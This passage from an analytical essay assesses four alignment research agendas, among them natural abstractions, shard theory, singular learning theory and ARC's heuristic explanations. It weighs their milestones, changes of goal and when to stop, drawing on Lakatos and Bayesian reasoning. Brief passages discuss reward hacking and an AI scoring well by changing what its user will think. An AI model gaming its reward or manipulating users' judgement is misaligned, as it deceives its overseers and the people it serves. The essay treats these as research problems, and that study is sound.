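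The founders also say that none of the existing non-profits working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. Timaeus, one of these non-profits, had aimed to demonstrate safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months. That period ended in February 2026, and the founders' assessment suggests that Timaeus missed its target.

Work on SLT has continued on a larger budget. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that one of Resolution's researchers used AI agents to translate the resolution of singularities theorem into Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. The theorem lets mathematicians change coordinates so that a complicated point in the loss takes a simple form, from which they can work out λ. The agents took about a week, wrote about 600,000 lines and cost about $135,000.

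Heisuke Hironaka had proved the theorem in 1964, so the new version is not evidence that SLT describes trained networks. It makes the theory easier to extend with AI, and Resolution says it has already used the library for this. Resolution now hopes to understand sampling better and use that understanding for patterning. Sampling is a sensible priority given the problems Ji and colleagues found. But the safety benefit depends on researchers using SLT to choose training data for a large model, and then showing that the model behaves better in situations the data didn't cover.

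## What makes a milestone informative

Timaeus could report that SLT's basic predictions had come true before anyone had used SLT to make a model safer. Whether that means the work is on course depends on what can fairly be expected of a theory in its first few years, and the researchers disagree about this. ARC now sets itself problems where it can tell if a method has failed. Wentworth has also set a few tests, but he doesn't organise his work around them, and he worries about defining an idea precisely before finding the right one.

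### Should a young theory face tests?

ARC bases its case for early tests on its own history. In ARC's account of 2025, Eric Neyman admits that before that year its researchers had "no particular benchmark" for deciding whether a method was good enough. They could have kept improving their estimators for years without learning whether the improvements mattered. Once they had to match random sampling, they discovered the details that made a method from 2022 accurate enough to do it. A clear test also makes it easier for outsiders to help. Mike Winer says in ARC's 2026 overview that ARC can now ask one academic to extend its work to transformers, the networks behind language models, and another to work on a problem from condensed matter physics.

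People have to write a test in the terms they already have, though, and in a young field those may be the wrong terms. When Copernicus put the Sun at the centre in 1543, his system predicted the planets' positions about as accurately as Earth-centred systems did. A patron who paid for accuracy might well have paid for a better Earth-centred system. One test even went against Copernicus. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Nobody measured such a shift until 1838, because the stars are much farther away than astronomers had supposed.

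John Wentworth argues that trial and error works well in engineering mostly where a solid theory has already narrowed the search. He prefers to get feedback by checking his mathematics against ordinary physical systems. If abstractions are natural, they should appear in gases and circuits, so he can study them there without an advanced AI.

*Research Agenda*, a forum post about building world-models for AI, warns that researchers who start with something too abstract, as in some theoretical work on agents, may not reach a practical method in time. It adds that those who start with something too concrete, as in some work on today's language models, may end up with a method that doesn't carry over to superintelligent AI.

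The story of Copernicus is a good argument for patience, but people tell it because he was right. Plenty of theories failed early tests because they were false, and their supporters could have made the same argument. How strongly a result counts for or against a theory depends on how likely the result was if the theory is true, compared with if it is false.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule uses those two likelihoods to update the odds that the bet is sound. It multiplies the odds by the likelihood of the result if the bet is sound, divided by its likelihood if the bet isn't. For example, a bet with a 10% chance of being sound has odds of 1 to 9. If a test has an 80% chance of a pass when the bet is sound and a 20% chance when it isn't, a pass multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, which is a chance of about 31%. A failure divides them by four, to 1 to 36, or about 3%.

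All the numbers here are illustrative. Nobody has estimated them for a real milestone in any of the four agendas.

| Kind of test | Chance of a pass if the bet is sound | Chance of a pass if it isn't | New estimate after a pass | New estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Reassuring | 90% | 70% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Premature | 20% | 5% | 31% | 8.6% |

A failure on the reassuring test would be almost as damaging as a failure on the useful one. But researchers will pass the reassuring test 72% of the time, and each pass should barely change anyone's mind. They would need five or six passes in a row to provide as much evidence as one pass on the useful test, and those passes would have to be independent, unlike half a dozen results on similar small networks.

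By contrast, passing a premature test would be impressive, but failing it means little because the researchers would probably have failed even if their idea was right. The search for shifting stars was premature until astronomers had good enough instruments. Wentworth and Lorell's image editor, which took many shortcuts, was also a premature test. An experiment tests one version of an idea, and there are usually many others. A failure is much more useful if the researchers can work out why it happened, because they may then be able to rule out every version with the same flaw.

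A result can also test one claim well and another poorly. ARC's May 2026 results on wide random networks are strong evidence that deduction can beat sampling in at least one setting, which was not certain beforehand, but they are much weaker evidence that trained networks have usable explanations.

The absence of a published result is also evidence. If researchers run the useful test, publish half of their passes and never report a failure, then seeing no result should lower your estimate from 10% to about 7%. Timaeus's project on memorised benchmarks may be an example, though a project with a government partner might go unpublished for other reasons.

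### The milestones so far

The table lists the main public milestones of the four agendas. The last four rows are claims of progress with no stated test.

| Agenda | Milestone or claim | Set | Due | Outcome | Could it have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | Efficient algorithms for simulated environments | 2021 | Mid-2022 | Missed | Yes |
| Natural abstractions | Core theory in about three years | 2021, public in 2022 | About the end of 2024 | Late: the next main piece was still missing at the end of 2025 | Partly, since the phases could overlap |
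| Natural abstractions | An image editor good enough to show customers | 2023 | No date | Failed in 2024 | Yes, but a failure was hard to interpret |
| Shard theory | Nearby cheese attracts the mouse more, even at equal walking distance | 2023 | No date | Passed | Yes, but other theories allowed the same result |
| Shard theory | Steering can quickly change a language model's values | 2023 | No date | Partial: it changed sentiment and topic | Yes, but shard theory didn't have to be true |
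| Developmental interpretability | Many important structures form in phase transitions | 2023 | No date | Stages found, not always abrupt | Hardly, since "many" had no number |
| Developmental interpretability | Some idea of whether its methods can find circuits | February 2024 | Mid-2024 | Behind schedule in early 2025 | Hardly, since "some idea" is so vague |
| Developmental interpretability | Analyse GPT-2 | February 2024 | End of 2024 | Met, with larger models | Yes |
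| Developmental interpretability | Tell a memorised benchmark from real ability | By early 2025 | March 2025 | Apparently unpublished | Yes |
| Developmental interpretability | Safety improvements for frontier models | Early 2025 | February 2026 | Apparently missed | Yes, though "improvements" is loose |
| Heuristic explanations | Match sampling on random networks | 2025 | No date | Passed for wide, fairly shallow networks | Yes |
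| Heuristic explanations | Match sampling on a trained network with 432 parameters | January 2026 | No date | Open in August 2026 | Yes, but with no date for giving up |
| Heuristic explanations | The best possible contest algorithms avoid sampling | May 2026 | No date | Sampling methods led the first round | Only partly, since a better algorithm may exist |
| Heuristic explanations | A significant chance of finding out if ARC is going to fail | August 2026 | February to August 2027 | Pending | Unclear, since ARC named no decisive result |
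| Natural abstractions | Theory is going faster than expected | 2022 | None | One main proof was wrong | No test named |
| Developmental interpretability | Substantially more confident in the agenda | February 2024 | None | None to check | No test named |
| Heuristic explanations | Fastest progress since at least 2022 | November 2025 | None | Published results followed | No test of pace named |
| Natural abstractions | Natural latents are a major foothold | End of 2025 | None | None to check | No test named |

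Six of the dates in the table have passed, and researchers clearly met only one, the date for the analysis of GPT-2. Most of the successes are milestones with no date. This is partly because a milestone without a date is hard to fail, since researchers who haven't reached it can always say they are still working on it. Wentworth and Lorell deserve credit for calling the image editor a failure even though it had no deadline.

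The claims in the last four rows may well be true. Neyman has watched ARC since 2022 and is in a good position to say when its work sped up, but a reader who doubts him has no way to check.

### Late doesn't mean wrong

Five of the six dates slipped, but that is probably not a serious mark against the theories themselves, because most projects run late. Psychologists use the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that similar projects have usually run late.

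In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. The course coordinator then recorded the actual dates. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55.5. Only 30% finished by the date they gave as their best estimate. The researchers had also asked for a date in case "everything went as poorly as it possibly could", and fewer than half met even that one. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

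A new theory of neural networks should be harder to schedule than a thesis, which is a familiar kind of project and one these students had nearly finished. Teams may also forecast less accurately than individuals. In an article for the British Psychological Society, Jarrett describes later studies by Buehler's group in which business students predicted completion times even more optimistically after discussing them together.

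Suppose, again for illustration, that researchers with a sound theory meet their deadlines 30% of the time, like the students, and researchers with an unsound one do so 10% of the time. A missed deadline would then lower a 10% estimate that the theory is sound only to about 8%. The delay may still matter a great deal, because the theory might not be ready before advanced AI arrives.

The students' forecasts were still informative, because those who expected to take longer usually did. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. So when researchers say that one step will take much longer than another, that comparison may be more reliable than the date they predict for either step.

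Buehler and colleagues also found that students usually blamed their past delays on outside, temporary causes, and that their optimism disappeared when they had to connect their past experience to the new prediction. Wentworth did roughly the opposite in 2022, when he blamed conferences and training newcomers for part of his delay and left his forecast unchanged. His explanation may have been correct, but other delays usually come up the next year. He now has a little experience to go on, because natural latents took up most of 2023 and 2024. If the next foothold takes as long, counting from when he and Lorell turned to it in 2025, they will find it around the end of 2026, though one case is a poor basis for a forecast.

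### Doing the easy part first

When a project needs every one of its parts to work, starting with the part you know how to do is risky, because most of that work will be wasted if the hard part turns out to be impossible. It is still tempting to start there, because you make quick progress that you can report.

For example, suppose a project has an easy part that takes one year and has a 90% chance of working, and a hard part that takes two years and has a 20% chance. If you stop at the first failure, you will spend an average of 2.8 years if you start with the easy part and 2.2 if you start with the hard part. The chance of finishing both is 18% either way. Starting with a three-month pilot that would expose half of the hard part's possible failures, followed by the hard part itself, lowers the average to about 1.65 years.

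The order of tasks should depend on how likely each is to reveal a fatal problem per day of work, not on difficulty alone. A one-day check with a 10% chance of ending the project should come before a month's work with a 60% chance of ending it.

ARC solved random networks first, though it expects trained ones to be much harder. Its researchers reasonably defend this apparently wrong order by saying that they need an estimator before they can learn how an explanation should improve it. They have also been running something like a pilot on trained networks, using the tiny models in ARC's AlgZoo collection to look for problems with little effort, and they have found many. ARC says that fully understanding such models is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model, so these problems can't be dismissed as quirks of toy examples.

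Wentworth's choice of physical systems has a less obvious version of the problem. He asks why so many technical descriptions, from circuits to dependency graphs, consist of boxes joined by lines, and whether this reveals something general about natural abstractions. One reader of his 2025 report offered a simpler explanation, that people can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need far too many arrows for anyone to follow. Systems with neat diagrams are the ones people have already simplified. If Wentworth and Lorell test their theory mostly on those, they may be testing it where it is most likely to work.

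Researchers can sometimes test a late step early by supplying the results of the earlier steps themselves. ARC could plant a rare failure in a small network, write the correct explanation by hand, and see whether its estimator predicts the failure better than an ordinary search for bad inputs. If the search still predicted better, finding explanations automatically wouldn't be enough to make the method useful. Wentworth could build a small AI that stores its goal in a known place and try to redirect it. This would test whether redirecting works before he has the theory of abstraction he needs to find the goal in a real AI.

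### Results that don't need the theory

Passing a milestone is weak evidence for a theory if people who reject the theory would have expected the same result. Turner's forecast about steering has this problem, because steering can work whether or not models contain shards.

ARC's smallest success has the same weakness, because anyone patient enough could have got the result without believing that every network has a compact explanation. ARC's researchers easily matched sampling on a trained network with ten parameters, but ARC calls the analysis "pretty brute force". The network's possible inputs divide into a few regions, with a simple formula in each, and the researchers checked the regions almost one by one. The number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth, so nobody could do this for a large network.

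An estimate for a single network might be close by luck, so ARC's 432-parameter challenge requires contestants to show that their method works on average over many altered copies of the network, which they can make by adding noise to the weights. ARC also released five more networks with the same design, trained from different random starting points, and says that a good method should work on those too.

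Some of the evidence for natural abstractions comes from people outside the agenda. Shallow Review lists *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Huh and colleagues, among the area's outputs. If networks trained in different ways converge on similar representations, that supports Wentworth's bet about concepts. But Huh and colleagues didn't need natural latents for their work, so it isn't evidence that the mathematics of natural latents is useful, which is easy to miss when the paper is listed with the area's other outputs.

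It is hard to find an SLT prediction that differs from common sense. Many people expect networks to learn simple things before complicated ones, and they could have guessed some of the stages that Timaeus found, though not the measured changes in the LLC. A reader of Wentworth's 2025 report suggested where a sharper test might lie. Suppose a network is trained to detect whether an odd number of bits in some hidden set are switched on. Knowing all but one of those bits doesn't help, so gradient descent gets no signal from partial progress and, for a large enough set, practically never learns the rule. Bayesian learning can still find the rule because it considers every parameter setting. On tasks like this, SLT's usual Bayesian picture should differ from real training, and researchers could find out how much the theory has to change.

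The simplest protection is to compare a theory-based method with the best ordinary one. In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, the organisers run each team's final entry on networks that nobody has seen, and AIcrowd set aside $80,000 of the final round's prizes for accuracy within the computing budget. The other $20,000 goes to the method that ARC thinks does most to improve its understanding. This split is good because ARC can reward a promising idea that isn't yet competitive, and everyone can still see which method was more accurate.

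### Theorems and the models people use

All four agendas have made more progress on theory or small models than on anything a developer could use. This is more worrying because their proponents have not yet shown that the first kind of progress reliably leads to the second.

Winer's overview lets readers see how much of ARC's plan the milestones cover. It lists four requirements: estimators that work on many kinds of computation, a way to find structure during training, a way to handle real data, and a definition of what the AI should be aligned to. Mechanistic anomaly detection is an optional fifth. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. If the four requirements were independent and equally difficult, each would have about a 56% chance of being met. Fully meeting the first would then raise the total from 10% to about 18%, and wide random networks are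 only part of that requirement.

The definition of what to align to has had the least attention. ARC would need a mathematical function, even one that is very slow to compute, that scores the model's outputs or the resulting state of the world. Winer favours an approach that leaves hard questions to the user's future judgement. But an AI could then score well by changing what the user will think, so the function has to distinguish improving the world from persuading the user that it has improved. This is the same problem as in the diamond example, with the user's opinion in place of the camera footage.

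A better estimator for random networks wouldn't show whether anyone can write such a function. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and says it will be years before ARC can test its methods for writing one. Until then, ARC could pass all its own tests for estimators and still not know whether it has anything safe to apply them to.

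## When a change of goal is progress and when it is retreat

All four agendas have changed direction at least once since 2022. A researcher who changes goals after a disappointment may have learned something from it, or may only be putting off judging whether the work has succeeded. In both cases, researchers tend to report that they now see the problem more clearly, so readers need some other way to tell the two apart.

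### Hard core and protective belt

The best-known rule for telling progress from retreat comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he argued that people should judge whole research programmes, not single theories. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up and a protective belt of other assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. Newton's laws of motion and gravity formed one such core, and the belt included assumptions about which planets exist.

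Urbain Le Verrier twice protected the core of a theory, Newton's laws, by proposing an unseen planet, but only one of his predictions came true. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain this, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of that spot. Mercury was also straying from its predicted orbit, so he proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades and never found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it.

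In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) imagined astronomers who fail to find a planet they had predicted. They propose that a dust cloud hides it, and when a satellite finds no cloud, they blame the satellite's instruments. He still counted this as good science if each new explanation makes a testable prediction and some of these predictions come true. He called such a series of changes progressive. He called a programme degenerating if its supporters only explain failures after the event. His example was Marxism, whose followers predicted that workers would become poorer, then used a theory of imperialism to explain rising living standards.

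A prediction also has to be surprising. It counts as new only if neither a rival programme nor common knowledge already implied it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Imre Lakatos.

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished between whether to accept a theory and whether to work on it. Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, applied this distinction to Copernicus. He thought sixteenth-century astronomers had better reasons to accept the older Earth-centred systems, but that some of them could still reasonably develop the new one. Copernicus turned out to be right about the Sun, but that doesn't mean his first followers had enough evidence to believe him.

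ARC's leaders talk about their work in much this way. Paul Christiano gives the riskier of ARC's two bets less than even odds of success and works on it anyway. By contrast, when Timaeus reported in early 2025 that it had verified SLT's key predictions, it gave a reason to accept the theory, at least in part. Accepting a theory requires stronger evidence than deciding to work on it.

Laudan also proposed a rule for when to work on a research tradition. As von Eckardt (1990) summarises it in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, working on a tradition is rational if it is progressing faster than any of its rivals, measured by how well its theories solve problems over time. She criticised the rule, using cognitive science as her main case. The rule would be hard to apply to these four agendas because each chooses its own problems. For example, ARC could raise its score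 by solving twenty more problems about random networks without getting any closer to understanding a trained network.

### Four changes of direction

The table shows one change of goal from each agenda. The four changes are of different kinds, and each kind can go wrong in its own way.

| Change | Kept | Given up or set aside | New prediction | Checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions, 2022: narrowed the goal | Different minds share many concepts | Giving an AI human values in full | An AI's own concepts can express some other safe target | Not yet |
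| Heuristic explanations, 2025: replaced the goal | A network's behaviour has a compact explanation | A general language for heuristic arguments | Deduction can match random sampling on every architecture | Confirmed for wide, fairly shallow random networks; open for most trained ones |
| Developmental interpretability, early 2025: moved to applications | SLT describes real networks | Treating verification as the main job | The LLC can tell a memorised benchmark from real ability | No published result |
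| Shard theory, by early 2023: left the theory | Real systems develop several influences for different situations | Working out how shards negotiate | Steering can quickly change a language model's values | Partly, but the theory didn't imply it |

John Wentworth widened the range of targets he would accept, which reduced what his theory has to deliver. Such a change is progress if researchers have learned that part of the old goal was impossible or unnecessary. Wentworth hadn't shown that, but he did take on a new risk, since an AI's concepts might express none of the targets well. He said he would find out by experiment, but his later reports describe no experiment that compares the targets, so for now the change has mostly made his agenda easier to complete.

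Wentworth made a better change when he and David Lorell replaced the theorems about infinity with natural latents. Critics had pointed out that the Telephone Theorem, taken literally, excluded a gear's speed from the natural abstractions. Rather than defend that exclusion, the pair found conditions that apply to finite systems. From these they derived a guarantee about when one agent's concept can be worked out from another's, which the old theorem didn't provide. The new version therefore covers more than the old one. But nobody has yet used it to make a surprising prediction about a real network and then confirmed the prediction, so it meets only the first half of Lakatos's standard.

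Of the four changes of goal, ARC's has the best claim to be progress. The matching sampling principle commits ARC to a claim about every architecture, and its researchers have already confirmed it in one setting where most people would have run the network many times. But that setting hardly involves the hard core, which is about what networks learn in training. It would be a bad sign if ARC responded to the first round of its contest by restricting the principle to wide, shallow networks. So far it has changed the shape of the networks in the contest without changing the principle.

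When researchers move to applications, they usually make bolder predictions, because a tool that doesn't work is hard to explain away. Timaeus made bold predictions for 2025, and none has a published confirmation. Even a success might not have supported SLT. If the LLC had distinguished memorised benchmarks from real ability, but an ordinary measure of curvature had done so equally well, someone who rejected SLT could have built the same tool. This is plausible because Ji and colleagues found that ordinary curvature explained almost all of the rise in loss very close to their billion-parameter network.

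Timaeus's earlier switch from "phase transitions" to "developmental stages" looks worse by this standard, because the new claim was easier to confirm. The switch should have lowered Timaeus's confidence in the original idea.

Alex Turner's departure is harder to classify, because there is no later version of shard theory to compare with the first. He has adjusted one part of it, his claim that training with rewards needn't produce an AI that wants reward. In 2023 he limited the claim to certain training methods, which removed some possible counterexamples and added no prediction. He later argued that today's reward hacking isn't a counterexample either, but he also made a prediction that could prove him wrong. The second adjustment is much more respectable than the first, even though his test is very demanding.

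### Can anything count against a bottleneck?

Wentworth argues that if many plans need a theory of abstraction, the theory stays useful whatever happens to any one plan, including his. That would make most of these questions matter less for his own agenda.

This is partly right. A problem that blocks progress toward many goals is worth solving even if one of those goals turns out not to be worth pursuing. But researchers might change their minds about working on it if they found a way around it, or if their first partial solutions didn't help because another problem also blocked progress.

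The abstraction agenda's goal could be reached without its theory if an ordinary training method reliably aimed an AI at a chosen concept, even in cases where the human raters make mistakes. Wentworth thinks this is unlikely but possible. ARC may still run into Wentworth's problem, even though its explanations don't need to use concepts that people recognise, because it also needs a function that scores how well things have gone in the world.

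If natural latents are a major step toward solving a problem that blocks many alignment plans, people working on other plans should find them useful. The most ambitious attempt to apply them, the pair's own image editor, failed. One crude attempt is only weak evidence against the claim, but several more years without any outside use would be strong evidence against it.

Wentworth was encouraged in 2022 that other theorists had arrived at roughly the same problem, but he later largely gave up hope of wider agreement. If agreement was evidence that the bottleneck was real, the lack of it should be evidence that it wasn't. That evidence is weak, because researchers also follow funding and fashion.

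A real bottleneck can still be the wrong thing to work on. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, compare choosing what to research to making an investment, where you weigh the value of the possible results and the chance of getting them against the cost. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one problem blocks eight plans and you have a 2% chance of solving it in time, while another blocks two plans and you have a 20% chance. For the same effort, you would unblock an average of 0.16 plans by working on the first and 0.4 by working on the second. Slow progress therefore counts against Wentworth's agenda even if he is right about the bottleneck, because the longer the next foothold takes, the lower his chance of finishing before advanced AI arrives.

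### What by-products support

The other common defence is that the work has been useful even if the theory is wrong. Lakatos gave the example of William Prout, an English chemist who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measurements disagreed (chlorine's weight is about 35.5), and Prout blamed impure samples. His supporters therefore looked for better ways to purify chemicals, and repeatedly found them. Lakatos thought this programme would have been worthwhile even if Prout's idea had been completely unfounded.

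Prout's supporters had reason to expect their by-product, since they couldn't test the idea without purer samples. Duerr and Fischer describe a stronger argument, in which researchers say they will learn something important whatever happens. Physicists said this about the Large Hadron Collider, because either finding the Higgs boson or ruling it out would have been highly informative.

ARC made a similar argument in 2022, when it expected to end up with a more precise problem even if it got stuck. Wentworth and Lorell also expected to learn something from their image editor even if it didn't work, but they learned very little. A promise that a project will be useful even if it fails is a forecast, and it can be wrong. The physicists could justify their promise because, unlike Wentworth and Lorell, they knew in advance what each result would mean.

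By-products can make a theory worth working on, but they are usually poor evidence that it is true. Laudan insisted that it is irrational to accept a theory because doing so serves some other purpose, such as advancing a biologist's career in Stalin's Soviet Union. Producing a useful tool is a much better purpose, but the tool supports the theory only if getting it would have been surprising had the theory been false.

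Activation steering and Resolution's computer-checked library of mathematics fail this condition, because each could work just as well if the theory behind it were false. ARC's estimators for random networks do better. ARC's conjecture implied that methods that match sampling exist, so its researchers looked for them and found some.

Steering does support confidence in Turner. He forecast it before most people took it seriously, and he admitted that the later work on Gemini was disappointing. A funder could reasonably back his next project for those reasons, even without believing in shard theory or expecting him to work on it. Turner also credits the theory with prompting his maze experiments, though a fair account has to include the time he spent arguing about the theory before he ran any experiments.

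### Is the standard unfair to a young field?

Lakatos took most of his examples from physics and chemistry, where people broadly agreed on what a planet was and how to weigh a sample. Researchers who study neural networks still disagree about what a network's natural parts are and what would count as explaining a network. Even an agenda's hard core can be unclear, as David Matolcsi found when he tried to write up ARC's plans. If funders demanded confirmed predictions this early, they would favour whatever is easiest to measure. Timaeus would then look better than Wentworth largely because it had chosen more measurable questions.

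This is a fair objection to half of the standard. Lakatos partly accepted it, and said that people should treat young programmes leniently because they may need decades before their predictions start to come true. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend complained that if this leniency has no time limit, no one ever has to abandon a programme.

The other half doesn't require a mature field. On the day researchers announce a change, anyone can ask whether the new version commits them to more than the old one or to less. This works even in pure mathematics. Lakatos's dialogue *Proofs and Refutations* is about the rule that, for solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

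You could save the rule by declaring that the hollow cube isn't a proper solid, but you would learn nothing. You could instead add 2 to the expected total for each sealed hollow and subtract 2 for each hole that goes right through. This new rule explains the hollow cube and also makes predictions about other shapes. For example, it correctly predicts a total of 0 for a picture frame with mitred corners, which has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces (16 − 32 + 16 = 0). Timaeus's change of wording was closer to the first response, and Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents were closer to the second.

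It also helps if researchers say in advance which changes they expect to make. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, going round a fixed Sun. Lakatos points out that this broke Newton's third law, and that Newton must have known his first versions were false. Newton then let the Sun move, added more planets and gave them size, mostly because the theory required it and not because observations had contradicted his model. ARC has announced a similar order, from random networks to trained ones. But Newton's crudest model already gave the elliptical orbits that Kepler had found for real planets, while ARC's matches no network that anyone uses.

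Wentworth's 2025 list of what natural latents can't yet do is useful for the same reason. If he later stops working on one of these problems, readers can ask whether he solved it, found he didn't need to solve it, or just moved on.

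## When to stop, and who should judge

When researchers change their goal, readers can tell immediately whether they have committed to more or to less. It is much harder to say when they should give up. Imre Lakatos favoured patience with young programmes, but without a time limit, that patience gives nobody a reason to stop. Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) that adding a limit would bring back the problem Lakatos was trying to solve, because what looks like decline may be the beginning of a long advance. Lakatos had criticised people who reject a theory at its first failure, but if they are allowed to wait five years, Feyerabend asked, "why not wait a little longer?"

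Feyerabend is right that no particular year is special, but waiting becomes less attractive as years pass without a convincing result. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a theory has a 10% chance of being sound. Each year, researchers have a 30% chance of a convincing result if it is sound and a 5% chance if it isn't. After three years without one, the chance that the theory is sound falls to about 4%, and after five years to about 2%. Someone who always stops after three years without a result will abandon 34% of sound theories, compared with 17% for someone who stops after five. These numbers don't determine when to stop, so researchers have to compare another year on the theory with whatever else they could do in that time.

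### Working to a deadline

A theory meant to make advanced AI safe has failed if it arrives after the AI does, even if it is true. In most sciences, a late theory is still worth having. Astronomers took until 1838 to measure the shift in the stars that Copernicus's system implied, and the delay harmed nobody. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment since about 2003, gave the risk of finishing too late as a reason for dropping its main research project. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), the field is working under a deadline, so researchers whose progress is slow enough should switch to something with a real chance of being ready in time.

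Nobody knows when the deadline is. Suppose it has a 15% chance of arriving each year. A project that needs five more years then has a 44% chance of finishing in time, and one that needs ten has a 20% chance. Each year of delay removes 15% of the project's value. But a project that is always five years from completion still has a 44% chance each year, so its leaders could keep concluding that they should carry on. To notice the problem, they have to keep their old forecasts and count how often their expected completion date has moved.

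Google DeepMind's interpretability team says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It especially values work that would help if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work, is only two to five years away. One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. This is a good argument for letting some people follow their curiosity, but Newton and Darwin had no deadline, whereas alignment researchers may have to finish before AGI arrives.

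AI may also speed up the theory, as Resolution hopes. If it can, researchers may not have to finish a theory before powerful AI arrives, but only state the remaining problems precisely enough for AI to solve them and people to check the answers. John Wentworth thinks human understanding will still be the limit, because a better expert can't help a client who doesn't know what to ask for. MIRI's Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think people should not attempt alignment until they have found ways to make people smarter.

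AI's help is limited for the reason Wentworth gives, but it is still useful. Suppose 80% of a ten-year project is work that AI can do ten times as fast, and the rest, deciding what to ask and whether the answer is right, takes as long as before. The project would then take 2.8 years, and even infinitely fast AI could not get it below two years. ARC should benefit most, because a computer can score any estimator that an AI proposes. Wentworth should benefit less while he is still looking for the right question. The same tools speed up AI development, which brings the deadline closer. So researchers have good reason to turn vague ideas into precise problems soon, but less reason to spend years on proofs that AI may be able to find.

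### Betting on a small chance

Low odds of success are not enough reason to stop. Paul Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, and a 10% chance of making advanced AI much safer may be worth a few people's work. This argument assumes that the odds are about that high, that success would bring a large benefit, that the theory would work where other methods fail, and that the same people couldn't do more good elsewhere.

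Nobody can directly check Christiano's estimate of ARC's chance of success. David Matolcsi put the chance at about zero, and several more years without success would be compatible with both estimates. A weather forecaster's 10% chances of rain can be checked over hundreds of days, because it should rain on about a tenth of them, but researchers make a forecast like Christiano's only once or twice in a career. If the true chance were 0.1% rather than 10%, the expected benefit would be a hundred times smaller, but the results might look the same for years. The best available check is to ask the same people to forecast many smaller results and see how often they are right.

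The size of the benefit doesn't settle much either. If success might prevent human extinction, then almost any odds above zero seem to justify the work, and by that reasoning no one would ever have grounds to stop. The same reasoning applies equally well to every rival plan, so high stakes are a reason to work on alignment but not to favour one theory over another.

The assumption about other methods matters because a theory improves the odds only if it works where those methods fail. Suppose ordinary methods have a 70% chance of being good enough, and a theory has a 10% chance of working. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 73%. If the theory works only in cases where ordinary methods would have worked anyway, the chance stays at 70%, and if it works only where they fail, the chance rises to 80%. ARC has a reasonable case for a figure above 73%, because its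 explanations are meant to catch failures that ordinary tests miss. But the four agendas could easily fail together, because they all need AI companies to adopt their methods, and all of them will probably be late if advanced AI arrives within three years.

Google DeepMind makes the strongest case that researchers could do more good elsewhere. It expects too much curiosity-driven basic science, because many researchers find it the most appealing work, and thinks the next person to join should probably do something more practical. This argument is more convincing for interpretability as a whole, which has hundreds of researchers, than for an agenda with ten. Researchers also can't always switch to other work. When MIRI dropped its project, some staff left because they had been particularly suited to the old work. A mathematician who gives up a theory of neural networks won't necessarily be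 as useful on a team that tests chatbots.

Researchers can't recover the years they have already spent on a project, so those years alone are no reason to continue. Suppose a team needs four more years for a 5% chance of success, and could instead start a new project with a 10% chance of the same benefit in the same time. It should switch, whether it has spent two years on the old project or twenty. It should still consider the skills it has gained, if they improve its chances, and its failures, because they are evidence. People who dislike quitting tend to continue because of the time they have spent, while forgetting what they learned.

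### Groups that changed course

Three well-known groups have publicly given up or scaled back an ambitious bet since 2020. Their reasons show what actually changes researchers' minds.

| Decision | Time spent before it | Main reason given | New priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, December 2020 | Nearly four years | Progress was too slow | Finding a better plan |
| MIRI, 2023, announced in January 2024 | About ten years since it put technical research first | Less hope for alignment in time, more for policy | Policy and public communication |
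| Google DeepMind, March 2025 | A little over a year | Simpler methods worked better | Other ways to study models |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | A few years | Complete understanding was still "far out of reach" | Practical tasks on current models |
| Anthropic, December 2026 | About five years | Present-day safety work needed the team | Work that pays off within 6 to 18 months |

In 2017, MIRI began a project to find new foundations for AI that would make it easier to align than systems trained by gradient descent. In December 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope to make it their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong. He still had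 some hope for the theory, and a few of his colleagues stayed to try to rescue the project. The decision may well have been right, but the leaders based it on their own sense of how fast they were progressing. MIRI kept most of the research secret, so outsiders couldn't check the verdict or learn much from the failure.

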